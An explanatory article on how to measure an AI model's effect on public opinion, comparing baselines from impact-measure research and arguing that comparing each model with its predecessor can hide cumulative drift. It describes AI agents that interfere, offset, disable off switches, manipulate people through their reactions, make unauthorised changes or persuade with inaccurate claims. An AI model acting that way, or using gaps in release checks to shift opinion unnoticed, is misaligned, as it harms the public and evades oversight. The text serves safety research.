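# Measuring each AI model's effect on public opinion against its predecessor, and the cumulative drift this can hide

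## What it means to measure a model's effect on opinion

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about many things, including politics. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast quantity of it. Companies replace that model every few months, usually without changing the product's name. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replaced the GPT-5.6 models in the main chat tab with GPT-6 Sol for most paying subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for people on the free and Go plans, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

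Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether the new version of its model changes public opinion on some policy. A survey asks people how far they agree with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Before AI assistants existed, the average answer was 50. A few months after the new version replaced the old one, it was 54. How much of that 4-point increase did the new version cause?

The answer depends on what the 54 is compared with. The average has risen by 4 points since the old survey, but that rise reflects everything that happened in those years, including recessions and elections. If the average would have drifted to 51 by now in a world without assistants, then all the assistants together, old and new, account for 3 points. If it would now be 53.8 had OpenAI left the old model in place, then replacing that model accounts for 0.2 points. These figures are made up, but each of the three differences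 answers a different question, and a headline about "the effect of AI on opinion" could refer to any of them.

A baseline is the alternative state of the world against which one measures an effect. Sometimes that state really existed, like the old survey. More often it is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Of the four numbers in the example, pollsters can observe only the 50 and the 54. The 51 and the 53.8 describe worlds that never came about, so researchers have to estimate them, usually from a group of people who did not get the model in question. From here on, opinion impact means the difference a model makes to the distribution of opinions in a population, compared with a stated alternative, without which the difference has no definite size.

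A measured effect depends on what it is compared with, in medicine as well as in AI. Ben Tappin, who has helped run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, notes that the same drug can look good against a placebo and useless, or even harmful, against the treatment patients already get. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, he applies this to what people know about public questions. In two experiments, people looked into US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an ordinary internet search, or not at all. Those who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than those who searched the web. Compared with material written by experts, chatbots have had mixed results and have sometimes done worse.

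Tappin holds that no counterfactual is more correct than another in itself, but that anyone who wants to know the effect of chatbots on society should compare them with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. That alternative depends on the period considered. On the day of the October swap, most ChatGPT users would otherwise have talked to GPT-5.6. Over a longer period, they would otherwise have read a newspaper, searched the web or asked a friend. Tappin also notes that wide adoption changes the alternatives. For example, the friend may be busy using a chatbot.

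Developers already tend to compare a new model with its predecessor. When OpenAI replaced a model earlier, in August, its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) listed the new models' safety scores beside those of the old one.

A related problem comes up in research on AI agents, where an impact measure is a penalty added to an agent's objective for changing its environment more than its task requires. People's beliefs can count as part of that environment, since an agent's words can change them. The penalty then needs a baseline, just as the survey does.

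### Four things that go by the same name

After choosing a baseline, evaluators still have to decide what to measure. People use "a model's influence on opinion" to mean four different quantities in public discussion, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

The stance a model expresses is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers ask the model political questions and grade its answers for slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than the company's earlier models, and estimates from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that when bias did appear, the model was mostly giving its own opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, or answering a heated user with heated language.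 These measurements cover only the model's text, not people's opinions before or after reading it.

A model's stance, meaning the opinion it gives when asked, is also an unreliable guide to the slant it adds when it does something other than answer political questions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had language models polish people's social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to keep the meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed, in a consistent direction on most topics. The correlation between the models' stances and the bias they added to posts was a moderate 0.41. On atheism, the models' stance was favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

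Willingness to persuade is a separate property. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as a message that appears intended to shape or change what someone believes or plans to do, whether or not it works. The test needs no human subjects. One model is told to argue for a claim, a second plays a person who starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point belief scale, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade. The 600 claims range from harmless facts to incitement. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) later found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

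All of that concerns models told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a small open model without that instruction, which ordinary users don't give. The model typically gave balanced replies that acknowledged several views. After further training on harmless examples of persuasion, the rate at which it tried to persuade unprompted on conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. So how often a model tries to persuade can change considerably between versions, even on topics the new training didn't cover.

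Researchers can also measure a model's power to persuade, which is how far people's answers move when the model argues with them. This requires human participants and a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They define the persuasive effect as the average opinion after the conversation among people whom a model tried to persuade, minus the average in a group that had no persuasive conversation. If the control group in the imaginary survey averages 50 and the people who talked to the model average 60, the effect is 10 points.

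The study also shows how much the measured effect depends on the baseline. A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people nearly 12 points relative to no conversation. In a direct comparison, it moved them 3.5 points more than the version from the previous August. In separate arms, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people only about 3 points more than a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. Some experiments include several baselines by design. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people in the immigration arm either watched an unrelated video, watched a human advocate make the case for under a minute, or discussed the issue with a chatbot.

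A strong control can even reverse the sign of a model's measured effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Its non-AI control group received comparable material without talking to a model, in this case a set of cards arguing for one side. On health questions, people who talked to a model with a hidden goal, but no instruction to manipulate, were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who turned over the cards. The cards in the health trials were unusually persuasive, which Akbulut and colleagues say may explain part of the difference, so the result doesn't show that the model made people more cautious.

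The same experiments give the best evidence for measuring a model's willingness to manipulate separately from its power to persuade. In the public policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when its instructions called for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they did not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' effects.

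Even a well-measured change in agreement does not show that behaviour has changed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) starts from the observation that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match, and measures both what people think and whether they sign real petitions.

Most people who worry about AI and public opinion are thinking of a different effect, the one on a whole population over months of ordinary use. The laboratory figure doesn't measure this effect, as the running example shows. Suppose the laboratory effect is 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which would leave about 4 points. If one user in twenty ever has such a conversation about this policy, the average across all users moves by 0.2 points. The one in twenty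 is a guess, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody knows how many people will sit through a long political argument with an AI outside a paid survey.

Other considerations push the figure up. People use the same assistant day after day, and small influences may build up. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested single exposures to ready-made answers, and leaves open whether the shifts last and whether repetition would deepen them. People also pass on what they pick up. Tsirtsis and colleagues find, in a mathematical model and in simulations on real social networks, that a small slant in how an AI edits posts can grow into a much larger shift in average opinion as people respond to one another. That result depends on their model of how people influence each other, but a trial in which each participant uses a chatbot alone would miss such an effect.

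In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define longitudinal effects as changes that grow, or only appear, with continued use. They are especially concerned with persuasion that happens in small amounts over many sessions. Longer trials can detect some of it. The trials they describe last three to twelve weeks, and most measure loneliness, attachment or dependence. In trials this long, some participants drop out, volunteers are not typical, and people may chat differently when they know their chats are being logged. Field studies follow people who use assistants for their own reasons, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the assistant's influence from everything else in their lives.

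A laboratory trial can therefore measure a model's power to persuade and, with follow-up, the effects over the next few weeks. Stance and willingness can be measured without a trial, using only the model and a way to grade its output. Laboratory trials mostly can't measure the population effect, and Akbulut and colleagues say their one-to-one design only partly addresses worries about society as a whole.

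### Average and spread

The average opinion of the imaginary policy can be 50 in a country where everyone answers close to 50, or in one where half the people answer 0 and the other half 100. A model could turn the first country into the second without changing the average. This is why the definition of opinion impact refers to the distribution of opinions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a formula that makes the two kinds of change easy to see. In their model an AI sits between people and alters the opinions they read from one another. An opinion *x* comes out as

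f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the point the AI treats as neutral and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of the original opinion survives. Apply it, for simplicity, directly to what people think. Take two people at 20 and 80, and let *m* be one half. If ν is 50, they move to 35 and 65: the average stays at 50 and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. If ν is 60, they move to 40 and 70. The gap again halves, but now the average has gone up to 55. In general the formula multiplies every gap by *m*, wherever ν lies, and leaves the average alone only if ν happens to equal it. A company that checked averages and nothing else would pass the first AI as harmless, though it had pulled everyone halfway to the middle.

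The spread of opinions can also widen. Akbulut and colleagues record a "strengthened" belief when someone moves further in the direction they already leaned, for instance from 60 to 90 or from 40 to 10. If an assistant moved one person from 60 to 90 and another from 40 to 10, their average would stay at 50, but the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 80.

People who argue publicly about chatbots are often arguing about the spread of opinion, without saying so. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that social media polarises people and that chatbots do the reverse. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis questionable at best. A survey that reported only the average level of agreement could not show who is right.

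### Influence and learning

Suppose the average rises from 50 to 55 after people talk to an assistant. The assistant may have told them accurately what the policy would cost and who would benefit, which most people would call learning, or it may have frightened them or made the figures up. Opinion impact is 5 points in either case.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Rational persuasion offers people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these, while manipulation bypasses or wears down their ability to reason. Tappin similarly separates the quality of persuasion from its size, and adds that a chatbot that led voters to switch parties using accurate evidence and fair argument would not obviously have harmed anyone. Measuring opinion cannot settle whether people's learning should ever count against a model, because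 that is a question about values.

Researchers can at least check what the model told people while changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their conversations and rated 81% of them accurate overall, but the rate differed between versions. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

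## How impact-measure research arrived at the stepwise baseline

Impact measures are used in reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer who sets the reward seldom thinks of everything the agent might disturb. If a robot earns points only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot loses no points for knocking the vase over. Nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general rule that penalizes change itself.

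Most proposals share one form, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out roughly as follows:

total reward at step t = r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

The state sₜ describes the whole environment at time step t, and the action aₜ leads to the next state, sₜ₊₁. The function r gives the reward for the task. The baseline state bₜ₊₁ is the state the designer has chosen to compare with the actual state, and the deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two as a single number. The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

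At a good setting of λ, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the second or two the robot saves by doing so. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. Good settings can be hard to find. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

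That leaves the choice of b and d. The baseline b has caused more of the trouble.

### From the starting state to the last action

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent began to act:

starting-state baseline: bₜ = s₀

Comparing the world with its starting state works in a room where only the robot moves. Elsewhere, this baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people make, and the agent can reduce the penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, no action can return the world to its starting state. With this baseline and either of the two main deviation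 measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, which researchers call interference.

To leave other people's changes out of the bill, the baseline has to include them. Write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵗ(s) for the state after t such steps. Then

initial inaction baseline: bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀)

is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed something close to this in 2017, a comparison with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two are slightly different, because an idle machine can influence its surroundings just by being there.

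The initial inaction baseline also fails when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact.

In the experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the rescue earned 50 points and the episode lasted 20 steps. With a hypothetical penalty of 2 points for each step away from the baseline, an agent that saves the vase on step 2 and then leaves it alone loses points for about 18 steps and finishes with 14. If it puts the vase back on the belt soon afterwards, and the vase breaks on step 6, it loses points for about 4 steps and finishes with 42. So the agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then destroying the vase. Researchers call this offsetting. The Future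 of Life Institute's summary of the first relative reachability method (2018) used an earlier name, overcompensation.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the now standard way to avoid this:

stepwise inaction baseline: bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁)

The stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, starting from the state it had actually reached. The agent is therefore penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. Lifting the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 2 points. On the next step, the vase is already safe on the floor and would stay there if the agent did nothing, so doing nothing incurs no penalty. Putting the vase back on the belt would incur a further penalty.

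In the grid experiments, agents with the stepwise baseline did well on both tests. They left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt, whichever deviation measure the researchers used. The starting-state baseline also did well on the vase test, but only because the vase happens to be intact at the start.

Turner and colleagues saw a further advantage in stepwise inaction, which concerns how the world comes to suit human purposes. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world is already arranged well. One who uses initial inaction assumes that ordinary processes will arrange it well if the agent stays out of the way. One who uses stepwise inaction assumes that people will keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, and the agent isn't penalized for their responses.

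The post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, which proposed an early version of the stepwise baseline, identified a drawback of that last feature. If the measure doesn't penalize an agent for people's reactions, the agent can have large effects with little penalty by acting through people. A commenter agreed, called this an incentive to manipulate, and thought it potentially very bad. It hardly matters in most of the grid-world examples, where the affected objects, such as vases, don't react to the agent, but it matters a good deal for an AI system whose actions consist of talking to people.

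### Measuring the distance

The two best-known deviation measures both count options rather than objects. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, starts from how easily the agent could get from one state to another. If the quickest route from state s to state x takes n steps, the reachability R(s; x) is γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if no route exists. The penalty is then

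d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states and the sum runs over all of them. In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce it.

Averaging over all states makes the measure sensitive to the size of the damage. Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In another grid test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Either way of pushing it is irreversible, but pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, rules out many more future states than pushing it along an open row. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, so the agent takes the slightly longer path to avoid it.

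Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces "which states could I reach?" with "how well could I pursue other goals?" The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal number i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for the action of doing nothing,

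penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The method divides this by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, so that the units don't matter. It then multiplies the result by λ and subtracts the product from the task reward. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, 30 by default, and in one test five were enough. Their explanation is that breaking things tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once, probably including the one the designer meant to specify.

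The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming *more* able to pursue the auxiliary goals. This matters when the agent has an off switch. An agent that disables the switch keeps all the abilities it would have lost on being turned off, and a measure that penalizes only losses does not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

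The attainable utility formula has the stepwise baseline built in, since it always compares an action with doing nothing in the current state. Relative reachability originally used the initial inaction baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise one in a revised version of their paper. The best combinations in their tests were attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, and a version of relative reachability that used initial inaction and penalised only irreversible changes.

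### Effects that arrive later

Suppose an agent on the roof of a tall building drops a vase. One step later, the vase is still intact in the air. By the time it hits the pavement, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the previous step, so the broken vase is part of the baseline. The plain stepwise comparison therefore gives the agent almost no penalty for dropping the vase.

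The standard fix is an inaction rollout. After each action, the designer uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two predictions k steps ahead, Iᵏ(sₜ) and Iᵏ(bₜ). The vase breaks in only one prediction, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later moments, giving less weight to distant ones.

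The off switch shows how much the repair can matter. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing on that step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent can still disable the switch on the second. The difference is exactly 1. With γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Their version without rollouts failed this test.

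Rollouts require a good model of the environment. They also predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after its action, which is awkward for actions that need a follow-up. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a jump, the predicted agent leaves the ground but doesn't prepare to land. The researchers suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next.

A harder problem remains even if the predictions are perfect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty of, say, 10. Once the agent is outside with the door open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the new baseline includes the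 broken vase. Walking away therefore adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it wouldn't cancel the first penalty, and a measure that penalizes any change could even add another 10.

The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is fine. Leaving the door open incurs a penalty of 10, so the agent closes it to avoid the penalty.

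Krakovna has also used a driving example. A car has to accelerate to get anywhere, but after that, doing nothing means continuing at a constant speed towards a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light further along the road. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gets no penalty for driving on, and stopping counts as a departure from the baseline.

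In both cases the penalty was the right size and came at the right moment, but it could no longer influence the decision that mattered. After each action, the stepwise baseline moves to the state the agent has produced, so anything already in motion counts as part of the baseline. Comparing each new AI model with its predecessor moves the baseline in the same way.

Doing nothing can also be a poor default for reasons unrelated to delay. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving there would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline spills it anyway. Following the road might be a better default, but someone who knows about roads has to specify it. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause, not to be a safe plan.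 Lindner and colleagues still consider safe baselines for continuous control, such as driving, an open problem.

### Which effects should an agent undo?

By 2020 the stepwise baseline was widely used because it removed every incentive for offsetting. The door example makes that look less like an advantage, because closing the door offsets an effect of the agent's own action, and anyone would want the agent to do it.

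In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether an effect should be undone depends on the purpose of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its other effects, but the vase on the conveyor belt should stay intact because saving it was the point of the task. No baseline separates these cases by itself. Stepwise inaction discourages undoing in both cases, while initial inaction encourages it in both. A designer who wants delayed effects penalised properly therefore has to accept some incentive to offset, or find another way to protect the results of the task.

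Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to the initial inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect those results. The designer rewards the agent for every step the vase is intact, rather than once for lifting it off the belt. In the earlier example, each step away from the baseline carried a 2-point penalty. If each step with an intact vase earns 3 points, leaving the vase off the belt nets 1 point a step, which the agent would lose by putting it back. They argue that this is a reasonable demand, because designers can't list everything an agent should avoid but should be able to specify what it is supposed to achieve.

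Lindner and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this solution. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They suggest mapping causes and effects, then forbidding the agent to undo anything that follows from reaching its goal while allowing it to undo the rest. This works only for tasks with a clear goal and requires someone to supply the map.

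Krakovna has suggested another solution for tasks where rewards are rare. The designer keeps the initial inaction baseline but restarts it from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the baseline restarts with the vase safe, so the agent has nothing to gain from breaking it. The baseline doesn't restart between rewards, so an agent on its way to the shop still closes the door. The method needs rollouts at each restart to catch effects that haven't happened yet, and it doesn't suit tasks that give small rewards for partial progress.

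The age of a change may matter as well as its purpose. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that an incentive to undo recent changes is mostly useful, but an incentive to undo old ones is dangerous because people will have made decisions that depend on them. It is useful for a robot to shut a door it has just opened, but a robot that tears down a bridge it built ten years ago, because the bridge wouldn't otherwise exist, could kill someone. The same concern would apply to an AI system with a reason to push public opinion back to where it once was.

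### An agent that ties its own hands

In July 2020 Stuart Armstrong raised a different kind of objection in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Such an agent is exploitable because it can lose reward to its surroundings and get nothing in return.

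In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. If the red button is n steps away, the robot's ability to pursue that goal is γⁿ. A step towards the red button raises this number and a step away lowers it, and the penalty applies to both.

The direct path to the blue button takes eight steps, during which the distance to the red button falls from seven squares to three and then rises back to seven. With γ = 0.8, the ability to reach the red button rises from 0.21 to 0.51 and falls back to 0.21, so the penalties add up to about 0.60.

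Suppose the robot can also take an action that stops it from moving south for a long time, with no penalty beyond the one for impact. Because the last step to the red button is a step south, the best the robot could then do for the auxiliary goal is to wait on the square above the button until the block ends. Its ability to pursue that goal drops from 0.21 to nearly zero, for which it receives a single penalty of at most 0.21. After that, walking to the blue button doesn't change how soon it could reach the red one, so the walk adds no penalty. Blocking itself saves the robot about 0.40 in penalties, but it never had any reason to go to the red button, so it has restricted its choices only to change the comparison.

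Armstrong shows that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same defect as the stepwise baseline, with which the argument is often associated. In a follow-up that month, he traced the cause to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do if it tried, so an agent can change its penalty by changing what it could do. If the measure depends only on states, as a distance between two sets of survey answers would, the agent has no such reason to limit its own abilities. The distinction isn't entirely clear, because a designer can describe a locked door either as a missing action or as a fact about the world.

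One commenter on Armstrong's post welcomes the behaviour in some cases, because an agent might give up general abilities and keep only the narrow one its task requires, which is roughly what a designer of cautious agents hopes for. Either way, time-inconsistency is a much stronger objection to measures based on the agent's options than to any particular baseline.

### Later work

Researchers still choose the stepwise baseline, often for the original reasons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers all three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and keeps that method's comparison with a fixed baseline action.

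*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what a language-model agent changed with what the user had authorised it to change, which avoids the question of what would have happened otherwise. Across 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This method works when a user's request sets a boundary in advance. It is hard to apply to public opinion because nobody has authorised an AI model to change opinion by a given amount.

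The most useful later result for small, repeated effects comes from Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*. They charge the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline. As Naiff and Goel write it, the charge at step t is

γ · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; bₜ)

When we multiply each step's penalty by γᵗ, as is usual for discounted rewards, and add the results over n steps, the intermediate distances cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent began at the baseline, the sum is γⁿ · d(sₙ; bₙ), the discounted distance at the end. The agent receives a penalty at each step, but the total depends only on where it finishes.

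This differs from stepwise inaction when the agent reverses its own effects. Suppose the world is a line, only the agent moves, and there is no discounting. If the agent takes ten steps to the right, its total penalty is 10 under either method. If it takes five steps right and five back, the total under stepwise inaction is still 10, one for each move, while the method of Griffin and colleagues adds 5 and then subtracts 5. The subtraction rewards the agent for closing the door on its way out. It also rewards putting the rescued vase back on the belt, if the baseline is a world in which the vase breaks.

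Both methods penalize ten steps in one direction ten times as much as one, because reinforcement learning adds up an agent's penalties over time. A stepwise baseline can therefore account for small immediate effects as long as something keeps a running total. There is no running total if each step only has to stay below its own limit, as when a developer checks one model release at a time.

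## Comparing each new model with the one before it

A developer about to replace one model with another usually wants to know what the replacement will change. The prior-model baseline makes that question precise by comparing a world in which the new model is deployed with one in which the old model stays in use.

Number the models 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of release, and pick a survey date some time after the release of model n. If Y stands for the average opinion in the population on that date, then

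step effect of model n = Y(model n in use) − Y(model n−1 kept in use)

The two worlds share the same history until release day. In both, people have already talked to models 1 to n−1 and hold the opinions they had after those conversations. In the running example, the average is 54 with the new version and would have been 53.8 with the old one, so the step effect is 0.2 points.

Because Y is an average over many people, a model can have a step effect without being more persuasive than its predecessor. In the earlier estimate, one user in twenty had a political conversation with a lasting effect, which moved the average by 0.2 points. If people like the new model better and one in ten has such a conversation, the average moves by 0.4 points. The step effect is then 0.2 points, even though the effect of each conversation is the same as before. A laboratory trial that gives every participant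 one conversation of the same length would show no difference between the models.

The definition also works for other summaries of opinion, such as the share of people who agree. To catch any change in the distribution, an evaluator can replace the subtraction with a distance between the two distributions, such as the average number of points people would have to move to turn one into the other. For the two people pulled from 20 and 80 to 35 and 65, the step effect is 0 when measured by the average and 15 when measured by this distance.

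If OpenAI had kept its old model in October, some of its users might have moved to a newer one from Anthropic or Google. So when several companies release similar models in the same month, each can correctly report a small step effect, because its users could have found much the same thing elsewhere, even if the releases together have a large effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will assume from here on that there is only one developer and that each release replaces every assistant in use.

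### Four comparisons on the same numbers

The stepwise inaction baseline comes from research on agents, where Krakovna and colleagues define "doing nothing" as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. For AI assistants, the equivalent is to switch them all off on release day, so the baseline does not correspond exactly to keeping the old model.

For that comparison, suppose the average would have been 53 by the survey date without assistants. Some of the opinions people had picked up from them would have faded in the months before the survey, and some would have stayed.

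| Comparison | Alternative world | Average opinion there | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at the time of the survey before AI assistants | 50 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Initial inaction | Nobody ever deploys an assistant | 51 | 54 − 51 = 3 |
| Stepwise inaction | The developer switches all assistants off on the latest release day | 53 | 54 − 53 = 1 |
| Prior model | The developer keeps the previous model in use | 53.8 | 54 − 53.8 = 0.2 |

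Each successive comparison in the table shifts another source of opinion change from the measured effect to the baseline. The starting-state figure is 1 point higher than the initial inaction figure because it includes change unrelated to AI. The next figure is 2 points lower than the initial inaction figure because it excludes what remains of the earlier models' influence. The last figure is a further 0.8 points lower because it also excludes the change the old model would have gone on to cause if the developer had left it running.

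So the prior-model baseline leaves out both the influence that earlier models have already had and the influence that the predecessor would still have had. Stepwise inaction leaves out only the first.

### Where the analogy with agents holds and where it fails

Formally, the prior-model baseline is a stepwise baseline with a default action other than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues' definition allows for this, since their baseline is the state that results from following a "default" or "safe" policy, most commonly doing nothing. Turner suggested something close to a predecessor, a "dumber" policy trained to stand in for inaction at each step and help represent what should normally happen. He made the suggestion in a comment on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika).

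The old model is a reasonable default for comparison because people would normally keep using it if the new one were not released. If more than a billion people instead lost their assistants overnight, the disruption would affect what they read and talked about. An evaluator who compared the new model with that world would be measuring the effects of an unplanned shutdown along with those of the model.

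Like the stepwise baseline, the prior-model baseline moves with each step. If model 2 moved the average by half a point, that half-point is present in both worlds the evaluator compares when assessing model 3, so it cancels out of the subtraction. A shift of any size would cancel in the same way, whether or not anyone noticed it.

The analogy with an agent that does nothing fails because a predecessor left running keeps talking to people. Suppose model 1 raises support for a policy by 1 point a year compared with a world without assistants, and each year the developer replaces the current model with one that has exactly the same influence. After five years, support is 5 points higher than it would have been without assistants, but every step effect has been zero. A more sensitive test would not have detected the rise, because the replacements made no difference.

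This case is worse than the open front door example, where the stepwise baseline at least penalized the agent once. Here, no replacement counts as a cause of the continuing rise. The whole rise is attributed to the decision to deploy model 1, which had no predecessor to compare it with.

The default also changes as the developer acts. A robot's option to stand still is the same at every step, but the option to "keep the current model" refers to a different model after each release. If model 2 pushes opinion by 2 points a year and model 3 by 1.5, then model 3 has a step effect of −0.5 points after a year. Model 3 has therefore reduced AI's influence on opinion when compared with model 2, although it is still moving people in the same direction.

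According to Turner and colleagues, an advantage of the stepwise baseline is that it doesn't penalize an agent that does nothing. That seems fair for a robot standing still. But the prior-model baseline also gives a developer who stops releasing models a measured effect of zero from then on, regardless of how its last model affects public opinion.

### Penalties and thresholds

Once a new model becomes the default against which the next is compared, its continuing influence can drop out of the measurement. Even when the effect of each step is real and evaluators measure it correctly, whether the total is tracked depends on how the developer uses the results. An impact penalty adds them to a running total, but a release test usually does not.

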